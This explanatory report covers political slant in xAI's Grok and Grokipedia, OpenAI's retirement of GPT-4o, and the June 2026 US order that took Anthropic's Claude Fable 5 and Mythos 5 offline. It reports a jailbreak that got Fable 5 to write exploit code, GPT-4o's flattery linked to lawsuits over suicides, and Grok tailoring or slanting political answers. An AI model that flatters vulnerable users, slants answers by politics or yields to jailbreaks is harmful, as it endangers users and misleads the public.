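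The reporters could do this only because xAI had published its prompts after the May incident. Otherwise, an outsider could have seen that Grok's answers were changing but not which sentence had changed them. The method still misses instructions that aren't in the public record, such as the sentence Willison looked for. It also doesn't reproduce the live account on X, which reads threads and searches the web, or cover changes in training, which Musk said he would turn to next.

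### The complaint that chatbots lean left

Musk has long accused OpenAI of building "woke AI". According to Fox News, he and X later promoted Grok 4.20 as the least "politically correct" chatbot and compared its answers with those of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. If the other chatbots lean left, an edit that moves Grok to the right could bring it closer to the middle.

Good evidence supports the first part of this argument. Stanford's business school describes an experiment in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the answers of 24 models from eight companies to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models, including Grok, as leaning left, though Republicans saw a stronger lean. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of the political scientists Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, reports that people rated Grok the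 most left-wing on contentious questions among the major models released by late summer 2025.

Musk's frustration with Grok therefore had some basis, and the Times's description of the version without political instructions as "more neutral" depends partly on a comparison with chatbots that many Americans consider left-leaning. But the February edit could not make Grok more balanced, because it removed criticism of two named people. Changing Grok's answer about the greatest threat to civilisation from misinformation to low birth rates did not make it more balanced either, since a neutral answer would have explained that people disagree. xAI could have applied one general rule to all contested subjects, but several of its changes followed particular answers that had annoyed Musk.

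### Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion

Timoneda studied a later stage, when the answers differed between two releases of the model. The main experiment tested six systems with scripted users who differed only in a randomly assigned political identity. On abortion, for instance, a user reveals liberal or conservative views over several turns, asks whether abortion should be legal, and presses twice for a direct answer. Because the views are assigned at random, a consistent difference in the replies must come from the system's reaction to them.

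Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored each answer that took a position from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). They agreed on 93.9% of classifications. A human who checked 700 of them came within one point of the judges 78% of the time.

Grok 4.3 refused to take sides in 85% of its answers on abortion. When it took a position, its mean score ranged from 0.07 for strongly conservative users to 4.05 for strongly liberal ones, so even the latter got answers slightly on the restrictive side of the midpoint on average. Grok was also the only one of the six models whose answers about gun control followed what the user had said about abortion. On climate change, where 10 stands for the scientific consensus, it averaged 9.64 with users who had revealed nothing about themselves and 6.78 with strong sceptics.

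To compare releases, Timoneda used Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 that followed the same script, 50 for each political identity. These conversations were not part of the preregistered study, and only GPT-5.5 judged them.

| Mean score on abortion | Grok 3, February 2026 | Grok 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal users | 9.2 (strongly liberal) | 3.9 to 4.7, depending on the turn |
| Moderately conservative users | 1.9 | 3.6 |
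| Strongly conservative users | 0 (two answers only) | 0.8 |
| All answers, with refusals counted as 5 | 5.10 | 4.72 |

Grok 3 gave both liberals and conservatives answers that matched their views, although users usually had to press it twice first. Grok 4.3 still did this for conservatives but no longer for liberals. The two models also differed in which users they took a position with. At the second press, Grok 3 took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and only two strong conservatives, while Grok 4.3 took one with 32% of strong conservatives and 62% of moderate ones.

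The overall average moved by less than 0.4 points because it mixes refusals with real answers. If a is the share of answers that take a position and m is their mean score, then

average = (1 − a) × 5 + a × m.

If refusals are scored as 5, a system that refuses 85% of the time and otherwise gives answers with a mean of 3 scores 0.85 × 5 + 0.15 × 3 = 4.7, which looks almost perfectly centrist. In Grok 3's case, opposite answers also cancelled out. Scores of 9.2 for a liberal and 1.9 for a conservative average about 5.6, though neither received a moderate answer. An auditor who recorded only the average would have missed that Grok had stopped agreeing with one side.

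Timoneda writes that the data show a change in behaviour but cannot establish its cause. The change fits Musk's public statements, but it could also be a side effect of other training decisions. A developer trying to make a model less agreeable might get an uneven result by accident, and the moderate conservatives did get less conservative answers than before. The comparison covers only one subject, and nobody can extend it to others because Grok 3 is no longer available and only the saved conversations remain.

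Another test of Grok 4.3 had a more favourable result. Vetto, a company with its own benchmark of political neutrality, ran 54 scenarios with a simulated user over 26 to 30 messages. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, compared with 57% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 34% for GPT-5.5. The two results may be compatible, because a system that mostly declines to take sides can do well when judges score it for neutrality and still favour one group in the minority of cases where it gives an opinion.

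### Grok's choice of candidates in the 2026 midterms

On October 21, 2026, ahead of the November US midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 races. Convovo, led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, told the models to give one name and not to hedge. It asked the question three times per race through the API, with web search switched on.

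*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose the Republican in 952 of the 1,038 answers where it named a major-party candidate (about 92%), while GPT chose the Democrat in 1,082 of 1,111 (about 97%). Grok refused 375 times and GPT 313 times. Across all answers, Grok recommended a Republican about two thirds of the time and GPT a Democrat about three quarters of the time. Local politics did not explain the choices, since Grok picked the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch's article about the test.

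Grok's searches probably influenced its answers a lot. Its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. When Convovo turned search off and listed the candidates' names and parties in the question, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races. Because this test changed both the search setting and the question, it cannot isolate the effect of search. Still, a provider that decides which sources its chatbot finds may be able to shift political answers without changing the prompt or the weights.

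OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT, and Convovo found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps both refused the question. The results therefore apply mainly to software that other companies build on these models. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the researchers also noticed hidden instructions added to some of the requests to Grok, so programmers who use the API cannot assume that the model receives only their own text.

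### Grokipedia

In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes. Musk had called Wikipedia "Wokepedia", and xAI presented its site as a more neutral alternative. It opened with about 885,000 articles. It has far fewer readers than Wikipedia, but other AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026, so its wording can reach people who never visit it.

An encyclopedia is easier to audit than a chatbot because every reader gets the same text. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the biographies of up to 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians on both sites. For each sentence, a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) estimated the probability that its author supported conservatives and the probability that its author supported liberals. An article's lean is the average difference between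 these two probabilities across its sentences.

In February 2026, Grokipedia's article leaned further right than Wikipedia's for 89% of 572 Republicans, by 0.126 on average on a scale from −1 to 1. For 590 Democrats, the average difference was 0.001. In one typical case, both sites report that Mike DeWine, the governor of Ohio, signed a law against abortion in 2019, but Grokipedia also calls him "a longstanding pro-life advocate" in that sentence.

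Koch and Posztos then compared the lean with how politicians had voted in Congress, using a standard score that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to 1 for the most conservative. The shift from Wikipedia to Grokipedia was roughly

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × voting score.

A Republican with a score of 0.5 moves 0.18 to the right. A Democrat with a score of −0.3 hardly moves at all, and a more liberal one moves slightly to the left. Grokipedia therefore exaggerates the differences between politicians and also shifts them somewhat to the right overall. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. They also checked for more direct favouritism by comparing Republicans in races where Musk's political fund had spent at least $100,000 with Republicans in similar races without its money. The first group shifted by 0.172 and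 the second by 0.156, a difference well within the range of chance.

In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared 1,394 pairs of articles on people who had served in governments around the world. Four AI models, including Grok, rated each article on a five-point scale from "strongly biased against" its subject to "strongly biased in favor". They rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four rated Grokipedia as less neutral, although the difference was smallest in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians of the economic right, by 0.22 points for each standard deviation further right. Wikipedia's were somewhat more favourable to supporters of gay rights and immigration, though neither effect is large for a single article.

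Both studies rely on software to detect slant. The classifier in the American study cannot reliably distinguish a sentence that takes a conservative's side from one that accurately describes conservative positions, and an article about a strongly conservative senator has to contain many such descriptions. The four AI judges in the international study varied widely in strictness. Claude rated only 25% of articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, and all four gave the same rating in just 24% of cases. Vlahos and colleagues have not yet checked the ratings against human readers. They took their definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia, but 86% of ratings in a sample stayed the same without it.

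A reader who finds a slanted sentence on Wikipedia can edit it, argue about it on a discussion page and look up every earlier version of the article. On Grokipedia, users propose edits and xAI's system decides whether to accept them. The system has not reviewed proposed edits since about April 2026, according to a Lawfare investigation that Koch and Posztos cite. xAI also appears to have rewritten part of the encyclopedia in March 2026. Koch and Posztos copied the articles in February and again in November, so they could tell that the political shift had survived the rewrite.

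## The retirement of GPT-4o, and what is lost with an old version

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other model since the original ChatGPT, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Many people had built habits around it by August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the menu for most users. At the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

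Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, and soon offered GPT-4o again as an optional older model on paid plans. Free users never got it back, and subscribers could not fully rely on it after OpenAI began routing some emotional messages to other models in September.

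In November 2025, OpenAI gave programmers three months' notice that it would withdraw chatgpt-4o-latest, the API's name for the version used in ChatGPT. A spokesperson stressed that this applied only to the API, and the company had announced no date for removing the model from ChatGPT, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, which gave subscribers fifteen days to prepare, about a sixth of the time programmers had. The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking a promise to give "plenty of notice".

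### How many people still used it

In the January notice, OpenAI (2026) said it had brought GPT-4o back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and liked the model's warmth. It had since improved the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and retiring old models let the company concentrate on the ones most people used.

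*OpenAI Retires GPT-4o Model From ChatGPT Consumer App* puts the number of daily GPT-4o users at 800,000, which is 0.1% of 800 million. The true number could be lower, because OpenAI did not say whether the 0.1% was a share of its weekly users or of its smaller number of daily users. But a daily count leaves out people who used GPT-4o only occasionally.

The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could still choose it. Free users had to move to GPT-5.2, according to APH Networks' *OpenAI Kills GPT-4o, the Model That Praised Everyone to a Fault*. If one user in twenty had a paid plan, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could select GPT-4o. That is still a small minority, but the 0.1% figure is low partly because OpenAI had taken the model away from everyone else six months earlier.

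### What different customers kept

Business customers kept GPT-4o a little longer than individuals, and programmers kept some versions of it through the API for almost another year. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* sets out the terms for ChatGPT, and OpenAI lists the API dates separately.

| Customer | What they could use after the GPT-5 launch | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Nothing | August 7, 2025 |
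| Plus and Pro subscribers | GPT-4o as an optional older model | February 13, 2026 |
| Programmers using chatgpt-4o-latest | The version from ChatGPT | February 17, 2026 |
| Business, Enterprise and Edu customers | GPT-4o inside custom GPTs (chatbots that a customer sets up with its own instructions) | April 3, 2026 |
| Programmers using the first snapshot | The version from May 2024 | October 23, 2026 |
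| Programmers using later snapshots | The versions from August and November 2024 | January 14, 2027 |

Ordinary users kept the text of their conversations, which now continue on newer models. Some tried to make their own substitutes before the deadline (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

The API only partly solved the problem for these users, because it no longer offers the GPT-4o that most of them remember. OpenAI updated the ChatGPT version in March 2025 and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated snapshot. Wu found that it never did, so the newest fixed snapshot is from November 2024. Someone who moved from ChatGPT to the API after February 17 got an older model with the same name.

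Programmers also got less notice of the final shutdown than the six months OpenAI normally promises. OpenAI announced the January 2027 shutdown on October 14, 2026, three months ahead, and its list gives no reason. A developer on the OpenAI Developer Forum complained of a shutdown "without required notice".

### The #keep4o protest

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag between August 6 and 14, 2025. Two researchers read every post and marked which of ten themes it contained. About 13% of posts described relying on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. About 6% did both, so roughly a third expressed at least one kind of dependence. Most posts (59%) fitted none of the themes.

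One writer called GPT-4o "my partner in my creative business" and described its removal without notice as a huge blow. Others had given their chatbot a name and believed its character depended on GPT-4o. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. For this person, GPT-5 could not replace GPT-4o even if it was better at everything, because the chatbot would no longer be Rui.

Lai also suggests that private disappointment became a public campaign partly because OpenAI had given users no option. In Lai's test of this explanation, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The share was 52% among the 31 posts with the strongest words, such as "forced". These results fit the explanation but don't establish it, since someone who already thinks in terms of rights is also more likely to write "forced".

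The sample isn't representative of ChatGPT's users. The posts came from only 381 accounts, about four posts each, and people who didn't mind the change had no reason to use the hashtag. Lai adds that people write such posts for an audience and may exaggerate their grief. The 27% is a share of the posts in a protest campaign, so the share of GPT-4o's users who felt attached to it could be much lower.

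Wu followed the campaign for longer and in 38 languages, collecting 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts up to March 2026. Again, a fairly small group posted a lot. Posting peaked around the final removal in February. Users asked OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them in 46% of the posts that contained an explicit demand, and asked for GPT-4o back or opposed its removal in 42% (a post could do both). They asked for long-term preservation, for example through open weights, in only 3.5%.

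Wu used a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts, and has so far published only preliminary checks of the sorting on a sample of 200 posts. OpenAI will also shut down GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. After that, anyone who doubts the results can sort the posts again with another model, but can't repeat the original procedure.

### Tuned software and past decisions

Businesses and public bodies often adapt their work to one version of a model. They learn which instructions it follows reliably, write their software around its usual mistakes and check the results. A new version may be better on average and still fail at a task the old one handled well. OpenAI advises customers to compare both models' answers to typical requests before they switch, which they can do only while both are available.

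Some customers go further and fine-tune a model. They supply examples of the answers they want, and OpenAI trains a version of the model on them. The customer still has the examples afterwards, but OpenAI keeps the resulting weights and retires the fine-tuned version along with its base model. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and several other models in October. In the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, one developer asked the company to spare models that customers had "spent disproportionate amounts of time tweaking". Another threatened to move to Mistral, Chinese or open-source models rather than fine-tune with OpenAI again.

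Customers will soon be unable to repeat this training on a newer model through the same service. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to new organisations in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training there from January 6, 2027.

Retirement also makes it harder to review past decisions. Suppose a housing office used GPT-4o in 2026 to rank applications, and a rejected applicant believes that a foreign surname counted against her. The office still has her application and the model's answer, but to test her claim it would need to submit the application many times with her surname and many times with another, then compare the rankings. After January 2027 it will have no ordinary way to do this with the version that ranked her application. A newer model might treat both surnames alike, but that wouldn't show how the old one treated them. The office could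 have run such tests in advance, but only for the complaints it expected.

Even ordinary records of a retired model's answers can be hard to find. In October 2026, someone on the OpenAI Developer Forum asked for archived answers and logs from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that OpenAI had withdrawn, and nobody had replied a month later.

### Research that nobody can repeat

Researchers ran into this problem well before GPT-4o. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, an early model for writing computer code (the company now uses the name for a coding tool). AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 papers that mentioned Codex in their abstracts, probably an undercount because the search covered only one archive.

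OpenAI had offered Codex as a free test version for more than a year, so it had made few promises about it. Willison (2023) nevertheless thought, in *OpenAI to discontinue support for the Codex API*, that three days' notice was a strategic mistake because it shook people's trust in OpenAI as a platform to build on. The Decoder reported that, after complaints, OpenAI promised to keep supporting Codex for researchers. However, researchers had to apply, and OpenAI decided who qualified and offered access only for an unspecified "limited period".

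AI Snake Oil explained why a newer model is not a good enough replacement for an old one in research. If scientists repeat an experiment on a different model and get a different result, they cannot tell whether the original paper was wrong or the two models behave differently. As a result, an error in the paper may go uncorrected or a correct result may lose credibility.

The problem has since grown. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing published since 2018. Of these, 20,575 used closed models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, meaning models whose weights the companies do not release. By June 2026, 71.6% of those papers relied on at least one version whose retirement the provider had announced, and 34.3% on at least one that it had already shut down. For 1,348 papers, every closed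 model they had used from these companies had been shut down.

These shares must be higher now, because OpenAI shut down its remaining GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshots in October. GPT-4 alone appears in 6,513 of the papers, and GPT-4o, which OpenAI will shut down in January, appears in 6,502. Dong and colleagues found that only 14% of references to closed models named an exact snapshot, so readers often cannot tell which version produced a result, even while that version is still available.

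In medicine, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues searched abstracts for the names of models and found 8,931 uses in 5,242 papers (*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, 2026). In 42% of cases, the provider had retired the model before publication or had set a retirement date within two years of publication. Peer review takes up much of the time a model is available, and a third of the papers that used Claude Sonnet 3.5 came out after Anthropic had withdrawn it.

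Wolfrath and colleagues counted GPT-4o as having no end date because OpenAI had not yet announced one. If all 1,318 uses of GPT-4o met the two-year criterion, the share would rise to 56%, though papers from 2024 would not meet it. The researchers used GPT-4o's August 2024 snapshot to find the models' names in the abstracts, so OpenAI's January shutdown will affect their study too.

Keeping every old model available would not make all this research repeatable. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, looked at 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Only 18 used OpenAI's models and came with code and data that seemed complete. Thirteen of those turned out to be incomplete, so missing files stopped more of the attempts than missing models did. The team could run the other five but did not fully reproduce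 the results of any, though two seemed partly reproducible.

Careful records can also preserve part of a study. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that a provider withdrew four of the study's eight model versions a month after the measurements. Nobody can repeat the experiment as designed, but the researchers can still recalculate several of their main results from the 293 raw outputs they saved.

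### The case for retirement

A provider has good reasons not to run every old model forever. A hosted model occupies expensive chips whether it answers ten questions an hour or ten thousand. Suppose an old model needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each. Running one copy costs about $210,000 a year (8 × $3 × 8,760 hours), so a company with fifty old versions would pay more than $10 million a year to run one copy of each, and a popular model needs many copies. The company would also need staff to maintain the old models and fix security problems, and it could use the chips for newer models instead.

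By the same calculation, a limited service for researchers seems affordable. Running one slow copy of GPT-4o would cost a company of OpenAI's size very little, while serving hundreds of thousands of people a day costs much more. Cost is therefore a better reason for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu than for ending all access to it.

Safety is a more serious reason. GPT-4o was the model behind the flattery update of April 2025, and several families have blamed it for deaths. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a Californian who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts. Seven more lawsuits followed in November, four of them over suicides. The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market despite knowing it was dangerously agreeable. In its answer to the Raine family's suit, OpenAI denied causing the death.

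If GPT-4o harmed some of the people most attached to it, their attachment is a poor argument for keeping it. Some at OpenAI thought the model was unsafe. Wu reports that a member of OpenAI's technical staff who posts as Roon called it "insufficiently aligned" in November 2025 and hoped it would die soon. Wu also notes that OpenAI presented less "unhealthy" emotional reliance as one of GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o.

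Yet OpenAI's retirement notice mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any danger to users. The company also kept offering GPT-4o to subscribers for more than five months after the Raine family sued, and to programmers for much longer. It may have judged that the model posed less risk in business software than in long private conversations, or its lawyers may have advised against naming safety as a reason. The public evidence doesn't show how much the lawsuits influenced the decision.

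The lawsuits are also a reason to preserve the model, even if nobody should use it as a companion. Experts on either side might want to test how GPT-4o usually responded to someone in distress.

### Whether GPT-4o is really lost

"Lost" may be too strong a word for a model that its maker could switch on again. OpenAI was able to bring GPT-4o back in August 2025 because it still had the weights, and it may well still have them. Anthropic has publicly promised to preserve the weights of its models, but OpenAI made no such promise for GPT-4o in its retirement notices. OpenAI presumably does not delete a model as soon as it leaves the standard service, since some developers may be able to arrange access after a shutdown date.

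Stored weights make little practical difference to most people who relied on GPT-4o. A subscriber cannot talk to the stored model, and the housing office cannot use it to test the office's old rankings unless OpenAI agrees. Keeping the weights matters more to courts, regulators and historians, because a court can order a company to produce evidence that still exists. But while only the provider holds an old version, anyone who wants to use it to check the provider's conduct needs the company's cooperation or a legal order.

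To recreate GPT-4o as a particular user saw it on a particular day, OpenAI would need that day's system prompt and router settings, and ChatGPT's memory of the user's earlier conversations, as well as the model's weights.

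## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June 2026

On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Claude Fable 5, the most capable model the company offered to the public. Anthropic responded by cutting off everyone that evening, three days after the model's launch. Users had no warning, whereas OpenAI had given ChatGPT's subscribers fifteen days to prepare for the loss of GPT-4o.

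The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. Anthropic considers this model better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, so it offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations that defend computer systems. In Fable 5, the version for everyone else, safety classifiers redirected many requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

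### From launch to return

The trouble began when Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also supplies it with computing power. Amazon called officials about the jailbreak on Thursday evening, and at least five other companies had called by Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said the government had known about the planned launch and had not objected.

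Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, they gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both versions down, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details. Anthropic did not, and the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Fable 5's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
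|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch | General public | Selected organisations |
| June 12 | Commerce Department's letter | None | None |
| June 26 | Partial clearance | None | Approved US organisations |
| June 30 | Commerce Department lifts the controls | None until the next day | Approved US organisations |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores access | General public | Approved US organisations, with talks about adding others |

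Users lost access less than five hours after the letter. Anthropic normally gives far more notice before it retires a model. But few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so the harm to most users was probably smaller than when OpenAI removed GPT-4o.

### Why an order about foreigners cut off Americans

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. US export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The term also covers companies incorporated abroad. The order therefore applied, for example, to a hospital in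 London, a French student in Boston and Anthropic's own foreign engineers.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of every user. A payment card or an internet address can suggest where someone is, but a person in Boston may be a French citizen. The problem is harder with the API, where one company's software may send requests for thousands of people who have no direct dealings with Anthropic. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

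A provider that had already checked its users' passports could have obeyed the order without cutting off Americans, but passport checks reduce every user's privacy. If governments issue more orders of this kind, providers will have a reason to start checking.

Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a model deployed to "hundreds of millions of people". This may overstate the number of users. Claude's own app had far fewer monthly users, so Anthropic was presumably counting people who used its models through other companies' products.

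In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised those companies to trace every internal tool that might call the two models, including tools that switch to the newest model automatically. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, quotes the British MP Al Carns, who said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, argued that AI had become as essential as electricity and that others can shut off infrastructure they control.

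### A private letter with worldwide reach

The Commerce Department did not publish its order, and for four days the public knew its contents mainly from Anthropic's summary. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. A US official had already confirmed that the department sent it. Other details still depend on Anthropic's word, including its statement that officials gave it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The account of the 90-minute demand also comes from unnamed sources on the company's side.

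Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the regulations based on it, the Commerce Department can privately notify one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

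The letter to Anthropic was much broader. Lutnick cited two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other concerns the risk that a product will serve military intelligence in particular countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, yet he required a licence for every foreign person in the world, whatever their intended use of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this combination unprecedented.

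The department also had to treat the use of a chatbot as an export, although users receive only its answers. It had told companies in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, so it evidently thought the law needed changing.

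Legal scholars disagree about how serious this objection is. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible, partly because some answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed for, say, a cyberattack. But he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter, in which Lutnick restricted the models as a whole without mentioning particular kinds of answers.

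According to the Harvard Law Review essay, the department could also argue that access to a model might in effect give away the technology, because foreign companies can send the model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay's counterargument is that export rules already face a similar problem with ordinary software. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the rules do not treat showing that version to a foreigner in America as an export.

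Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. The department withdrew the controls a week later, so a court had much less reason to rule on them. Another government could therefore try the same approach without knowing whether it is lawful.

### The dispute over the jailbreak

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. The next day, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the fullest public account of the government's view in a post on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said the government had then acted reluctantly. Another source told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

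Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws Fable 5 had found as minor and already known. Anthropic later repeated the work of Amazon's researchers with other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. In one case, the researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do this too.

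An interested party ran these tests, but an outside expert supports part of Anthropic's case. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed out of proportion. The government has not published technical evidence to the contrary.

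Even if Anthropic is right about what the researchers obtained, officials could reasonably worry about what someone else might obtain. Fable 5's safeguards were all that separated the public from a model Anthropic would not release without them. Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but that somebody probably would eventually. The government might have seen a small failure as a warning of a larger one. Anthropic thought that small failures were unavoidable, and that a rule against them would stop every leading company from releasing new models.

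Secret information may also have influenced the decision. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had used Mythos. Anthropic said that officials had never raised this with the company, and it is unclear what evidence the government had.

Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply-chain risk. Sacks denied any connection. An official told Axios that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, which would explain why the department singled out one company. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the department would have treated a rival the same way. The order did not concern the models' answers to political questions, so it would not be political capture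 in the usual sense even if the motive was retaliation.

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had proposed a similar process in an essay earlier that month, based on third-party assessments and with protection against political favouritism. Ten days before the order, the White House had instead set up a voluntary system for reviewing models and disclaimed mandatory licences, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

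On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick what tests the department had relied on, whether it had tested every company's models against the same standard, what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A statutory process would normally provide much of this information. They also asked whether the department had skipped a notice process that the 2018 Act requires for newly controlled technologies.

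### The terms of the return

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. The annex covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. For the next four days, Lutnick controlled which organisations had access. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

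The effect extended beyond Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI announced that, at the administration's request, it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 only to partners approved by the government (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). OpenAI had received no public order. Two weeks earlier, one person familiar with the order to Anthropic had told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would not risk a fight with the White House.

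Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30. He wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, and to work with the government on protocols for the models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic's own announcement was more specific:

- Government testers will get early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, with Anthropic's staff helping them.
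- Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them reports on threats before publication.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to settle, since it had recently filed for a stock market listing at a valuation above $900 billion. It is therefore hard to tell how voluntary the new commitments were. After June 30, Anthropic no longer needed an export licence to supply Mythos 5 to other organisations, but it was still consulting the government about which ones should get it.

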